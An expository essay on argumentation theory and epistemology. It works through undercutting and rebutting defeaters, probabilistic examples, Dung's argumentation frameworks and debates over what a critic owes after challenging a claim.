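Nobody can undercut a deductive argument, because its premises entail its conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. Argumentation theorists usually call a reason to doubt a premise an undermining defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls it a "reason-defeating" defeater and gives the example of Mark, who believes that his computer has a hardware problem because his wife told him that Peter, a computer expert, thinks so. Mark then discovers that she heard it from John, who knows little about computers.

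Peter's opinion would have been good evidence of a hardware problem, so Mark's inference was fine. But Peter never gave an opinion, so Mark has lost his reason for thinking the hardware is at fault, although it may still be.

Pollock did not need a separate category for attacks on premises, because he held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters cover every case. Most premises are themselves conclusions of earlier steps, and a critic can rebut or undercut those steps. "It wasn't Peter" is a rebutting defeater for the claim that Peter gave an opinion, and therefore an undermining defeater for the claim about the hardware. A critic who denies a premise has still said nothing about whether the main conclusion is false.

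Sometimes there is no premise to attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Johnny, who believes he will turn into a zombie as soon as he dies. On reflection, he can't find any reason for this belief, and he realises that it is the kind of belief that needs one. The encyclopedia calls this a no-reason defeater. The men who had feelings about the number of coins in the jar were in a similar position.

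### The red lamp in numbers

Suppose that before anyone looks at x, the probability that it is red is 0.5. This is the prior probability, or prior for short. In ordinary light, x has a 0.95 chance of looking red if it is red and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. If x looks red, the probability that it is red becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Now suppose a red lamp is shining on x, which gives it a 0.95 chance of looking red whatever its colour. The 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.95, and the probability returns to its prior of 0.5, because looking red is no longer evidence of x's colour.

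It is easier to compare defeaters using odds, which are the probability that x is red divided by the probability that it isn't. Let R be the claim that x is red, E the fact that it looks red, and L the fact that the lamp is on. Then

odds of R given E and L = prior odds of R × P(L|R)/P(L|not-R) × P(E|R and L)/P(E|not-R and L).

The ratio P(L|R)/P(L|not-R) measures whether the lamp is itself evidence about x's colour. If x's colour makes no difference to how likely the lamp is to be on, the ratio is 1 and has no effect. The last ratio measures how strongly x's appearance supports R once we know about the lamp. It was 19 in ordinary light (0.95/0.05), and the lamp has reduced it to 1. A pure undercutter does nothing except reduce this ratio towards 1, so it can cancel the evidence's support but can't push the probability below the prior.

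A rebutter can lower the probability of a conclusion below its prior. Suppose there is no lamp, but the man who painted x says that he painted it white, and he is 99 times as likely to say this if x isn't red as if it is. The odds that x is red fall from 19 to 19/99, so the probability is about 0.16. A weak rebutter can leave the conclusion well above its prior. If the painter were only four times as likely to say it if x isn't red, the probability would be about 0.83.

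You can't always tell from the final probability which kind of defeater was at work. Suppose a faulty red lamp makes only half of all non-red objects look red. The last ratio is then 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the probability that x is red is about 0.66. The odds also fall from 19 to 1.9 if a painter says "white" and is ten times as likely to say so when x isn't red as when it is. But the proponent should reply differently in the two cases. If the painter is the problem, more evidence of the same kind helps, since another independent look in ordinary light would multiply the odds by 19 again. Under the original lamp, which makes everything look red, he could look at x a hundred times and learn nothing about its colour, so he needs a different kind of evidence or a different light.

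#### When the conclusion survives its argument

Suppose x came from a box in which nine objects in ten are red, so the prior probability that x is red is 0.9. In ordinary light, seeing that x looks red raises the probability to about 0.994. Learning about the lamp brings it back to 0.9, so x is still probably red even though its appearance no longer supports that conclusion.

Whether this collapse matters depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is 0.99, as it was for the ladder, the proponent no longer meets it. If 0.8 is enough, nobody needed the argument, and defeating it does not change what anyone should do.

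If the prior probability that x is red is 0.1, x's appearance would raise the probability to about 0.68, and the lamp would return it to 0.1. The critic could then correctly say that x probably isn't red, but her reason would be the low prior, since the lamp has only removed the evidence that x is red.

#### Mixed cases

Some information undercuts and rebuts at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory visitor who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line. The superintendent explains that red lights are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. In the original story, this only undercuts the visitor's belief that the widgets are red. But suppose the factory makes equal numbers of red and white widgets, and uses the lights on one in five of the red ones and three in five of the white ones. Learning that a widget is under the lights then reduces the probability that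 it is red to 0.25, because the lights are also evidence about its colour.

Information about a source can also reverse the evidence. Simon said that Herbert was incompetent, which makes Herbert's testimony worthless. If Simon had instead said that Herbert nearly always lies about swans, Herbert's statement would have been evidence against what he said. A critic who only wants to undercut an argument should therefore say that a source is uninformative and avoid suggesting that it is reliably wrong.

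### Arguments that attack each other

The probabilities above apply when everybody agrees about the lamp. In a longer dispute, people also argue about the defeaters. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments stand in such a dispute. His abstract argumentation frameworks contain only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Roughly, an argument stands if every attack on it has an answer.

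A set of arguments S defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. An argument without attackers needs no defence, so it belongs to F(S) whatever S is. To find out which arguments stand, we start with the empty set and apply F to it, then to each result in turn, until the set stops changing. This always happens if there are finitely many arguments. The final set is called the grounded extension.

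Let A be the argument that x is red because it looks red, and let B be the argument that x's appearance shows nothing about its colour because a red lamp is shining on it. B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so F of the empty set is {B}. Applying F again gives {B}, because nothing in the set attacks B and so A has no defence. Only B stands, and since nobody has argued that x isn't red, we should suspend judgement about its colour.

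Now suppose someone makes an argument, O, that the lamp is off. O attacks B, B attacks A, and nothing attacks O. F of the empty set is {O}. F of {O} is {O, A}, because O attacks A's only attacker. Applying F again changes nothing, so O and A stand and B doesn't. Argumentation theorists call the recovery of A reinstatement. In the murder trial, the attack on the second witness reinstated the plea of self-defence in the same way.

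In a third example, two equally strong arguments rebut each other. In a windowless room, Jones tells us that it is raining outside, and Smith, who is just as reliable, says that it isn't. The empty set defends neither argument, so F of the empty set is empty, and neither argument stands. Pollock calls this collective defeat and thinks we should have no belief about the weather.

If we then learn that Smith hasn't been outside all day, Jones's argument stands. The person who tells us about Smith may have no view about the rain, but her objection lets us draw a conclusion that we could not draw before. Similarly, when Simon discredited Herbert, he let us conclude that "all swans are white".

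*An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* describes a different calculation, which Pollock used in his 1987 paper. If no argument defeats itself, every argument is in at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. An argument succeeds if it is in at every level from some point on. In the example of the lamp and the claim that it is off, only O is in at level 1, and both O and A are in at every later level. Jones and Smith are both in at level 0, both out at level 1, and keep alternating, so neither succeeds. Dung proved that Pollock's method always gives the grounded extension when no argument defeats itself.

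#### What to do about a tie

Pollock thinks it is simply wrong to break a tie between conclusions by choosing one at random, as some theories of defeasible reasoning let a "credulous" reasoner do. He accepts choosing at random between two equally good picnic sites, since either is better than no picnic. But if the evidence equally favours two diseases, and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, a doctor should not choose at random. In both cases one should first admit that the evidence is tied and then decide what to do. The unchecked gun example relied on the same separation of belief from action.

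Pollock applies collective defeat to a lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, there is a very strong argument that it will lose. But if all the other tickets lose, that ticket must win, so the arguments about the others together form an argument that it will win. The arguments therefore defeat each other, and Pollock concludes that one should not believe of any ticket that it will lose. Other writers, including Henry Kyburg, who devised the puzzle, think this belief is reasonable. Pollock replies that someone justified in believing that a ticket would definitely lose should refuse to buy it at any price. Yet a one-dollar ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars is well worth buying. If he is right, a critic can object to "this ticket will lose" while agreeing that its chance of losing is 0.999999.

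#### What the diagrams leave out

Dung's frameworks do not record the content of an attack. In Pollock's later theory, arguments have different strengths, and an attempted defeater fails if it is weaker than its target. Suppose a very reliable label on x reads "white", and is stronger evidence than x's appearance. The argument from the label defeats the argument from x's appearance and is not defeated in return. A diagram of this dispute has one arrow, just like the diagram of the lamp case. But the label should lead us to believe that x isn't red, whereas the lamp should lead us to suspend judgement. *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* criticises much recent work on abstract argumentation for neglecting differences of this kind for the sake of technical simplicity.

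The frameworks also treat standing as all or nothing. Suppose two equally reliable electricians disagree about whether the lamp is on. Their arguments attack each other, and the argument that the lamp is on also attacks the argument from x's appearance. The empty set defends none of the three arguments, so none stands. Pollock says that an argument that is only "provisionally" defeated, like the argument that the lamp is on, can still prevent others from succeeding.

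The probabilities give a milder result. If the lamp has an even chance of being on, a non-red object has a 0.5 chance of looking red, which is the average of 0.05 and 0.95. Starting from a prior of 0.5, x's appearance then raises the probability that it is red to about 0.66, so the doubt about the lamp weakens the evidence without cancelling it. This better describes what we should think about x, although the frameworks are easier to use when nobody can supply the probabilities. If the standard of proof is 0.95, both methods lead to the same verdict, because the proponent can't meet that standard while the doubt about the lamp is unresolved.

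### Learning that one's own reasoning is unreliable

Suppose Ruth multiplies 37 by 43 in her head and correctly gets 1,591. A friend then tells her that her coffee contained a drug that makes people get half of such calculations wrong without noticing. It seems that she should now be less sure of her answer, even though the drug has no bearing on what 37 times 43 is. Philosophers call this higher-order defeat because the new information is about her reasoning.

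This case is hard to fit into the theory. The answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, so Ruth's reason for it is conclusive, and in Pollock's system nothing can undercut a conclusive reason. Standard probability theory gives a similar result, because it assigns a probability of 1 to anything that follows logically from what is certain, even if the reasoner may have been drugged. One could therefore say that the news about the drug should not affect Ruth's belief, because she reasoned correctly from premises she knows and her evidence is as good as it was before.

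But Ruth can't tell that she is one of the people the drug didn't affect. If a hundred people take the drug and do similar sums, about fifty will be wrong, and they will feel just as sure as the others. Each of them could say, "I checked my working and it looks right, so the drug can't have affected me." If Ruth said this, she would be relying on the reasoning she has cause to doubt.

A reasonable solution is to separate two arguments. One is the calculation itself, which is valid. The other is "I worked it out and got 1,591, so the answer is 1,591", which treats her working like an instrument reading. This second argument is defeasible, and the drug undercuts it. If Ruth normally gets such sums right 99 times in 100, her confidence should fall from 0.99 to about 0.5. It should stay higher than before she did the sum, because half of the drugged answers are still right. Since the wrong answers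 are likely to be spread over many numbers, 1,591 may still be far more probable than any particular alternative. Her friend can therefore make her doubt the answer without suggesting another number.

This solution has a limit, because Ruth also used her reasoning to work out what the news about the drug implied. If the drug affects all reasoning equally, she has as much reason to doubt that she should be less confident as she has to doubt the sum. This doesn't restore her confidence in the sum, but it suggests that people can act on doubts about their reasoning only when those doubts concern part of it and they can rely on the rest. It also matters how unreliable the reasoning is. Being told that everyone makes mistakes would hardly change Ruth's confidence, since she had already allowed for that.

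Philosophers also disagree about whether a bad reason for self-doubt can defeat a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Bergmann's view that a belief is defeated once the person consciously believes she has good reason to doubt its grounds, even if the reason is poor. Others require the defeating belief to be justified. If Ruth got the idea of the drug from a horoscope, she has a defeater on Bergmann's view but not on the stricter one.

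Bergmann does not extend his view to doubts that the person hasn't noticed. In his example, Chuck has a cognitive disorder that makes him think any report he hears between 4:15 and 4:30 p.m. is unreliable. At 4:20 a workman outside his house truthfully tells him that the crew is there to repair the water line, and Chuck, who isn't thinking about the time, believes him. Bergmann argues that Chuck knows why the crew is there, even though he would distrust the report if he thought about when he heard it.

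His view is more plausible as an account of what a person can sensibly go on believing than of who has won an argument. If any accusation of unreliability counted as a defeater as soon as the audience believed it, a critic could win by making one up. In a public dispute, it makes more sense to ask whether there is a good reason to think the reasoning is unreliable.

### Is undercutting a hidden form of rebuttal?

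One can try to remove undercutting defeaters from the theory by adding a premise. Someone who infers that x is red because it looks red seems to assume that x's appearance is a reliable guide to its colour. If we add this assumption to the argument, the lamp becomes a reason to think that a premise is false. Pollock's own definitions encourage this idea because they treat both kinds of defeater as reasons to deny something. A rebutter is a reason to deny the conclusion, and an undercutter is a reason to deny that the premises wouldn't be true unless the conclusion were.

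The hidden premise is harder to state than it seems. Suppose it is "if x looks red, then x is red", with "if" in its usual logical sense. To deny this is to say that x looks red and isn't red, but the lamp gives us no reason to think that x isn't red. A defender of the reduction can reply that we only have to doubt the premise, and that the lamp makes it doubtful. But the lamp does so by removing our grounds for thinking that x's appearance matches its colour, so it is again an undercutting defeater, this time of our support for the premise. The premise has to be something stronger, such as "x wouldn't look red unless it were red", which is the claim that Pollock says an undercutter attacks.

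Turning every rule of inference into a premise also seems to lead to a regress. If inferring "x is red" from "x looks red" requires a further premise that the inference is good, then using that premise seems to require another premise that it is enough. At some point people have to make an inference without listing everything that could go wrong with it. For example, a child who concludes that a ball is red because it looks red may never have thought about lighting.

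Even if the reduction works, it turns an attack on an inference into an attack on a premise. The critic who mentions the lamp then denies that x's appearance is reliable, but she doesn't deny that x is red, and she doesn't have to propose another colour.

#### Sturgeon's objection

Sturgeon argues in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that rebutting and undercutting work too differently for Pollock's account to be right. He imagines a pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote. When 87% say Republican, she concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. This undercuts her conclusion but gives her no reason to think it false.

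A rebutter defeats an argument because the two support beliefs that nobody can rationally hold together, such as that x is red and that it isn't. On the simplified version of Pollock's account that Sturgeon considers, an undercutter is a reason to believe that the poll's result is not due to how Texans will vote. But the pollster could rationally believe this and also believe that 87% of Texans will vote Republican. Sturgeon therefore asks why a reason for one belief should defeat a reason for the other.

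His own view is that an undercutter, unlike a rebutter, works only together with beliefs about what one's belief is based on. Suppose I think that x is red because I remember buying it in red, and I have paid no attention to how it looks now. Learning about the lamp gives me no reason to change my mind. It would give me a reason if I thought my belief was based on how x looks now.

Casullo (2018) defends Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejecting Sturgeon's claims that undercutters need such beliefs and that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways. *Undercutting Defeat* argues that Pollock was roughly right about beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, such as the pollster's, but agrees with Sturgeon that Pollock's account has problems with beliefs that people don't infer from anything. The belief that something is red, formed by looking at it,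 may be one of these.

A Pollockian can also answer Sturgeon's question by referring to the probabilities. The pollster's two beliefs are compatible, but once she knows about the coin flips, a result of 87% is no more likely if most Texans will vote Republican than if few will, so the poll no longer supports her conclusion. This answer doesn't explain what a person must believe about her own reasoning before she has to respond, which is the harder part of Sturgeon's challenge.

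That part matters less when somebody defends a claim in public. A proponent who offers the poll as his argument has said what his claim rests on, so the critic doesn't have to guess. If the proponent replies to the news about the coin flips by saying he really relied on past election results, he has given up the original argument and offered another, which the critic can also examine.

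## What a critic owes after challenging a claim

A critic can challenge almost any claim by asking, "How do you know?" She needs no evidence to ask this, and she can ask it again about whatever the proponent says in reply. Philosophers disagree about whether the proponent always has to answer.

Dialectical egalitarians think that a speaker must defend any assertion that somebody challenges, or else withdraw it. Dialectical foundationalists think that some assertions stand until the critic gives a reason to doubt them. Both names come from Michael Rescorla, who takes the egalitarian side. His *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) counts Jonathan Adler, Robert Brandom, Adam Leite and Michael Williams among the foundationalists. According to Bronner's *Assertions Only?* (2013), Rescorla's egalitarians include the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics and the founders of pragma-dialectics.

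What a critic owes depends on what counts as a reason to doubt. Rhode (2017), in *Argumentation*, defines foundationalism strictly, so that the proponent of a privileged claim owes nothing until the critic supports its negation. On this definition, if "x is red" were privileged, its proponent would owe no reply to a critic who pointed out that a red lamp was shining on x, because the lamp is no evidence that x is some other colour. That is hard to accept, so foundationalists do better with Bronner's looser wording, which only requires the critic to give some reason for doubt.

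### Should some claims be exempt?

One argument for exempting some claims is practical. Courts can't wait for conclusive evidence, so they start from defaults such as innocence, and other discussions may need defaults too. Rhode replies that philosophy, at least, doesn't need them, because nothing urgent depends on settling a philosophical question.

Foundationalists could say instead that researchers need some fixed assumptions to make progress, as scientists do when they work within what Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. Rhode answers that if philosophers want knowledge for its own sake, it is unclear why anybody needs it, and if they want it for some further purpose, this is the argument from practical need again. This answer overlooks that people who want to know something for its own sake still have limited time and can't re-examine everything first. But a lack of time only justifies postponing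 a question and doesn't show that it needs no answer.

#### The critic who never stops

In Bronner's example, Abe says it looks like rain tomorrow, and Bea asks, "Why think that's true?" He answers that the weatherman said so, then that he saw the weatherman on television, and she asks the same question each time. If Abe must defend every assertion that Bea challenges, and can do so only by making another assertion, he will never finish. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus used a regress of this kind to argue that nobody can know even that some things are true. Foundationalists conclude instead that Abe may stop somewhere.

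Egalitarians reply that Abe has to answer only if somebody asks, so the regress starts only when he meets someone like Bea. Even then, his failure to satisfy her doesn't show that he is wrong to expect rain. Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, argues that the regress is harmless, and combines an egalitarian view of discussion with a foundationalist view of justified belief. Abe's belief may rest on what he saw, even though he can't give Bea the same experience. Aijaz and colleagues similarly distinguish having enough evidence for a claim from giving arguments for it.

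Not everyone can give this reply. Leite ties having a justified belief to being able to justify it responsibly. If he is right, a critic whom nobody can satisfy may threaten the belief's justification as well as the conversation. Leite claims to have an answer to the persistent questioner, but Perrine argues in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism* that Leite doesn't have one.

Some philosophers accept the regress. Peter Klein holds that a belief would need an infinite chain of reasons to be justified to the highest degree, though knowledge requires less. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, defends this position, called infinitism, as the best answer to the regress that arises in discussion. Nobody can recite infinitely many reasons, so infinitism presumably requires only that Abe have another reason ready whenever Bea asks for one.

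Bronner points out that Abe doesn't always have to reply with an assertion. Suppose I say my pocket watch is broken, you ask why you should believe that, and I show you the visibly broken watch. I have answered you without making another claim for you to question. You can't ask me to justify the watch, because a watch is neither true nor false. The evidence needn't be conclusive. If I say Billy has been in the cookie jar, I can show you the empty jar and the trail of crumbs leading to his room.

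Bronner sees little reason to treat showing the watch as a silent assertion that it is broken, except to save the theory that only assertions can justify assertions. He compares defending an assertion to keeping a promise, since I can keep a promise to return your umbrella without saying anything.

His solution only works for things people can perceive, and it doesn't stop another regress. Bea could grant that there are crumbs on the floor but still ask why they are relevant. Abe can't answer this by pointing at something else, since she can ask why that is relevant too. So a critic who keeps attacking the inference is harder to satisfy than one who keeps attacking the premises.

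An egalitarian can also let Abe stop once he reaches something Bea accepts. On Rescorla's account, speakers may choose their reasons to suit what a particular audience accepts, which explains why some claims seem basic even though they can still be challenged. *Foundations for nothing and facts for free?* (2011) discusses the epistemic risk of doing this. The danger is that speaker and audience may agree on something false, as many doctors once did about the cause of ulcers.

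#### Obvious truths

Foundationalists can also appeal to examples. Rhode lists eight kinds of claim that might need no defence, with examples such as "I feel happy", "The armchair in front of me is burning", "All kangaroos are animals" and "1 − 1 = 0". It seems perverse to demand evidence for these without a reason to doubt them.

Rhode thinks this argument assumes what egalitarians deny. An egalitarian would accept the question about 1 − 1 and try to answer it, perhaps by saying that one less one is none. Rhode thinks egalitarians also assume what their opponents deny when they call foundationalists dogmatic, since foundationalists think a little dogmatism about such claims is fine.

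The armchair example supports foundationalism less than it might seem to. If someone shouts "The armchair is burning!", it would be foolish to reply "How do you know?", but mostly because there is a fire to put out. The speaker could answer the question by pointing at the chair.

#### Rhode's count of philosophy articles

Rhode finds no good argument for either view and so asks which one is more useful, which depends on what people in a discussion are trying to do. Rhode therefore classified 110 articles from 22 leading philosophy journals, taking the third article each journal published in every even-numbered year from 2006 to 2014. The classification uses Walton's categories, which distinguish dialogues by their goals. For example, an inquiry aims to establish conclusively whether something is so, while a persuasion dialogue aims to win over the other side.

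Rhode put 95.5% of the articles in the persuasion category. A writer who wants to persuade a doubter gains nothing by telling her she has no right to ask, so Rhode concludes that philosophers should in practice be egalitarians. Rhode means this to apply to philosophers who keep using intuitions and thought experiments as evidence after others have questioned their value.

The advice is sensible, but the figure supports it less than it appears to. Rhode apparently classified the articles alone and checked the results by reclassifying 22 of them. Walton's definitions also make the persuasion category more likely, because an article that argues for a thesis without claiming conclusive proof can hardly count as an inquiry. And most writers want to persuade many readers, not just the one who asked for a defence. If nearly all of those readers already accept the claim, a long defence may lose more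 of them than it persuades.

### Austin's definite lack

In his 1946 paper "Other Minds", J. L. Austin, whom Rescorla counts as a foundationalist, describes a person who says that there is a goldfinch in the garden and, when asked how he knows, mentions its red head. A critic may object that this isn't enough, but Austin thought that she must then have in mind "some more or less definite lack". She might say that a goldfinch also has characteristic markings around the eyes, or that woodpeckers have red heads too. If she can't specify anything when pressed, it is silly of her to go on saying "That's not enough." Austin added that "enough" means enough for present purposes, which doesn't usually include proving that the bird isn't stuffed.

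An egalitarian can accept much of this, because "That's not enough" is itself an assertion that the proponent's reason falls short, and so the critic has to back it up, whereas "How do you know?" asserts nothing. Austin also doesn't require the critic to offer a rival conclusion, since someone who mentions the missing eye-markings hasn't suggested that the bird is something other than a goldfinch.

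The rule is too strict if it means that a critic must accept whatever she can't fault. An experienced mathematician may feel sure, before she has found a mistake, that a three-page proof of a famous conjecture can't be right. She shouldn't keep telling the author that the proof is inadequate without saying where, but she can reasonably withhold her agreement while she looks for the mistake.

### How much guidance a criticism gives

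Van Laar and Krabbe think that argumentation theorists have focused too much on what proponents owe and too little on what critics owe. They use "burden of criticism" for what a critic owes when the proponent questions her criticism. Walton's "burden of questioning" is instead the obligation to raise criticisms in the first place. Parties in Dutch and Italian civil cases have a similar obligation, since the judge must accept any factual claim by the other side that they don't contest.

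Van Laar and Krabbe compare criticisms by how "directive" they are, or how much guidance they give the proponent about what to do next. A pure challenge gives very little, while a bound challenge, such as Wilma's question about arsenic, gives more because it names a possibility that Bruce has to rule out.

In an argued challenge, the critic questions something that everyone has taken for granted and argues that doing so is appropriate. Wilma might challenge the assumption that all life needs phosphorus by saying that recent findings make it time to reconsider it. She could also have practical reasons for setting the assumption aside. In a counterargument, she argues that Bruce is wrong, for instance by saying that she put arsenic-eating microbes in the tube. Bruce then knows exactly what he has to refute.

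Van Laar and Krabbe don't rank bound challenges, argued challenges and counterarguments against each other, and a detailed bound challenge can be more helpful than a vague counterargument. They rank bare denials lowest, along with pure challenges. If Wilma says "You're wrong" instead of asking "Why?", she commits herself to much more but tells Bruce no more about how to convince her. Taking the opposite view is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a critic to be helpful.

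A critic can save the person defending a claim a lot of time by saying which gap worries her. Suppose Bruce's case has nine possible gaps, Wilma is worried about only one of them, and he needs a day to close each. If she just asks "Why?" and he works through them in random order, he will take an average of (9 + 1)/2 = 5 days to close the one she is worried about, compared with one day if she names it.

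#### For all you have shown

Rescher's cautious assertion, †S, means only "for all you have shown, S", so it can become false during a discussion even though the facts about S haven't changed. For example, Wilma can at first say that, for all Bruce has shown, somebody rinsed the tube with a detergent containing phosphate. She can no longer say this once he shows her that the tube came sterile and sealed from the factory.

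She still runs a small risk. If Bruce had shown her the factory seal before she spoke, she would have been wrong about what he had shown. Even then, she wouldn't have had to produce any detergent.

Van Laar and Krabbe use this idea in a general formula for a helpful challenge to a claim T. The critic asks "Why T?" and adds that S is true and that S is a good reason against T. She can assert each addition outright or only cautiously. For example, T might be the claim that there is no phosphorus in the tube, and S the possibility that somebody rinsed it with the detergent.

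If Wilma is cautious both about whether somebody rinsed the tube with the detergent and about whether this would leave any phosphorus, she has nothing to defend. If she asserts only that somebody rinsed the tube, she has to defend that claim. If she asserts only that such a rinse would leave phosphorus, she has to defend that instead. If she asserts both, she has given a counterargument. In all four cases, Bruce has to convince her either that nobody used the detergent or that it would have left no phosphorus.

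The formula fits rebutting defeaters better than undercutting ones. If Bruce's test chemical had expired, that would not be a reason to think the tube contains phosphorus, so it would not be a reason against T. Wilma would have to challenge the step from his negative test to T.

A cautious assertion also doesn't indicate how likely S is. For all Bruce has shown, a burglar put phosphate in the tube last night. Austin's point that "enough" means enough for present purposes helps here, because without some such limit a critic could raise possibilities faster than anyone could rule them out.

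A challenge may also be too vague to help. *Criticism in Need of Clarification* (Van Laar, 2014) gives the example of a critic who says, "Why? Says who?" The proponent can't tell whether the critic would accept the word of an expert, of someone in a position to know, or of people in general.

Krabbe and Van Laar note that a critic can object to the arguer, or to the circumstances in which he is arguing, as well as to his view. She might refuse to take him seriously until he practises what he preaches. Her demand tells him how to get a hearing, but he could meet it without giving his claim any more support.

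### What the proponent may demand in return

Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish three requests a proponent can make when a critic's challenge gives him too little guidance. He can ask her to explain her doubt ("What makes you doubt it?"), to argue that his claim is false ("Why would there be any phosphorus in this tube?"), or to justify raising the challenge at all ("Why question that here?"). Whether she has to answer depends partly on what she has already agreed to.

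A presumption, in their sense, is a claim that the critic may stop accepting only if she is ready to account for doing so. It may be a starting point that the parties agreed on, or common knowledge in their setting. A vicar who climbs into the pulpit, for instance, takes on the presumption that God exists. A free concession is a claim that the critic has let pass for the moment, perhaps just by not objecting, and can take back at will. There are also claims that she has never conceded. Fixed concessions, such as the axioms in some mathematical discussions, are claims that the parties have agreed not to withdraw while the discussion lasts. Challenging one of these is a fallacy, so the table leaves them out.

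| The proponent's demand | The claim is a presumption | The critic conceded it but may freely retract | The critic never conceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain your doubt | He may ask, and she must answer | He may ask; she need not answer, but it is better if she does | He may ask; she need not answer, but it is better if she does |
| Argue that the claim is false | He may ask only if she denied it, and then she must answer | He may ask only if she denied it, and then she must answer | He may ask only if she denied it, and then she must answer |
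| Justify raising the challenge | He may ask, and she must answer | He may not ask | He may not ask |

The proponent may always ask the critic to explain a challenge, because the answer may help them resolve their disagreement. Van Laar and Krabbe usually don't require the critic to answer, since finding a convincing argument is the proponent's job. They do require an answer when the critic challenges a presumption, because the proponent may have entered the discussion relying on it. If Wilma, the critic, stops accepting the presumption that life needs phosphorus, Bruce, the proponent, needs to know why before he can decide whether and how to continue.

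Van Laar and Krabbe consider it a fallacy to ask someone who only doubts a claim for a counterargument, even when the claim is a presumption. Someone who questions what every biologist takes for granted, for example, doesn't have to show that it is false.

Van Laar and Krabbe compare this request with a remark by the philosopher David Miller, who follows Karl Popper in thinking that we should test claims by criticism instead of trying to justify them. Miller says that a proponent who is asked why he thinks something is true should reply "Why not?" He explains that this reply invites the critic to mention a disadvantage of the claim, not to argue against it or for an alternative. Although it looks like a demand for a counterargument, it is closer to what van Laar and Krabbe call a request for an explanation.

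A critic who has to justify her challenge argues that it is appropriate to raise it. Wilma might say that biology has changed and that setting aside the old assumption about phosphorus has become a fruitful way to do research. If she succeeds, Bruce must go back to defending his claim, and he will probably know from her justification which doubts to address. He isn't entitled to ask for a justification when the claim isn't a presumption, because she doesn't need permission to question something she never agreed to.

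#### Other views about presumptions

Rescorla thinks that a critic who questions whether I have a physical body owes me an explanation of her doubt. He calls this a "burden of explanation", not a burden of proof, and it is meant to help us find premises we both accept. Van Laar and Krabbe would also require her to show, if I ask, that the challenge is appropriate. She could easily do so in a seminar on scepticism. At a doctor's reception desk, just after I have said that my back hurts, she could explain her doubt clearly and still have no good reason to raise it.

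Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, thinks the critic's obligation depends on what the presumption is for. He calls a presumption cognitive if it is the most plausible candidate for the truth, and says a critic who rejects one may give any kind of reason, including an explanation. He calls it practical if people proceed on it to avoid the worse of two mistakes when they have to decide quickly. For example, Mark and Alice are invited to a party, and there is about an even chance that John, whom they detest, will be there. They agree that meeting him would be worse than missing a good party, so they presume he is going. If Alice still wants to go, Bodlović says, she has to give an argument that Mark can be expected to accept.

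His example of a cognitive presumption is that the Earth is round, which Diane asserts and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society, rejects. Suppose Steve undercut the familiar evidence so thoroughly that a round Earth and a flat one became equally plausible. Diane would lose her presumption and have to argue for a round Earth, but Steve would still have to argue for a flat one. If he had only doubted that the Earth was round, he would have nothing more to prove.

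Steve might reply that he never accepted the scientific evidence, so the Earth's roundness was never a presumption for him. Bodlović answers that, on the usual theories, a critic can't cancel a presumption just by withdrawing her agreement to the reasons behind it. Steve should recognise that most people at least as competent as he is accept those reasons. This answer is reasonable for the shape of the Earth, but disputes about what counts as common knowledge are often less one-sided. A proponent has a motive to call his claim a presumption, since he can then demand an explanation and a justification from anyone who questions it. The table doesn't help when the two sides disagree about which column applies.

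### The critic who keeps asking why

Under van Laar and Krabbe's rules, Bea may keep asking Abe "Why think that's true?" for a long time. She hasn't conceded any of his claims about the weatherman, so she doesn't have to explain her doubts. He can ask what would convince her, and if she won't tell him, she has made a poor move but hasn't committed a fallacy. Austin's remark doesn't apply to her either, as long as she only asks questions and never claims that Abe's reasons are insufficient.

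A critic can't accept every step of an argument and then go back to challenging its conclusion. Suppose Abe argues that it will rain because the weatherman forecast it, and the critic grants both that the weatherman forecast rain and that his forecast is a good reason to expect it. If she later challenges the claim that it will rain, she must also take back one of the things she granted. Van Laar and Krabbe treat failing to do so as a fallacy.

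Bea also has to give reasons for her doubt once Abe reaches a presumption. Suppose he says that people can usually recognise a weather forecast when they see one, and she asks why she should think that's true. He may now ask why she doubts it, and she has to answer. Van Laar and Krabbe call a refusal to answer the Fallacy of Thwarting, because she has taken away something they were both relying on and given him no reason he could respond to. They compare it to the behaviour of the peevish answerer in Aristotle's *Topics*, who obstinately refuses to grant what he should. Her refusal is also a form of the fallacy of evading the burden of proof.

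This is a compromise between egalitarianism and foundationalism. As egalitarians would want, Abe still has to defend the presumption if Bea explains her doubt and shows that it is in order. But if she only asks "Why?", he no longer has to guess what is bothering her.

The compromise depends on Bea and Abe sharing some presumptions. Van Laar and Krabbe think that even a philosophical sceptic accepts everyday presumptions while making small talk. But if Bea has made it clear that she takes nothing for granted, she may never owe Abe an explanation, and he can end the conversation. He won't have persuaded her, but he may as well still take an umbrella, since he has learned nothing new about the weather.

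### The critic who hides a decisive objection

Suppose Wilma rinsed the tube with a phosphate detergent this morning and hasn't told Bruce. He says the tube contains no phosphorus, and she asks whether he is sure. When he asks why she doubts it, she says she would like to see his evidence first. He spends a week on further tests, and then she tells him about the detergent.

She never conceded his claim about phosphorus, so according to the table she has broken no rule of the discussion. Van Laar and Krabbe would say that she played badly, because they think a critic has a responsibility to disclose the objections she knows of. If she had hidden her reasons for challenging a presumption, they would have accused her of thwarting. It seems odd to judge her so much more leniently here, when she has wasted just as much of his time.

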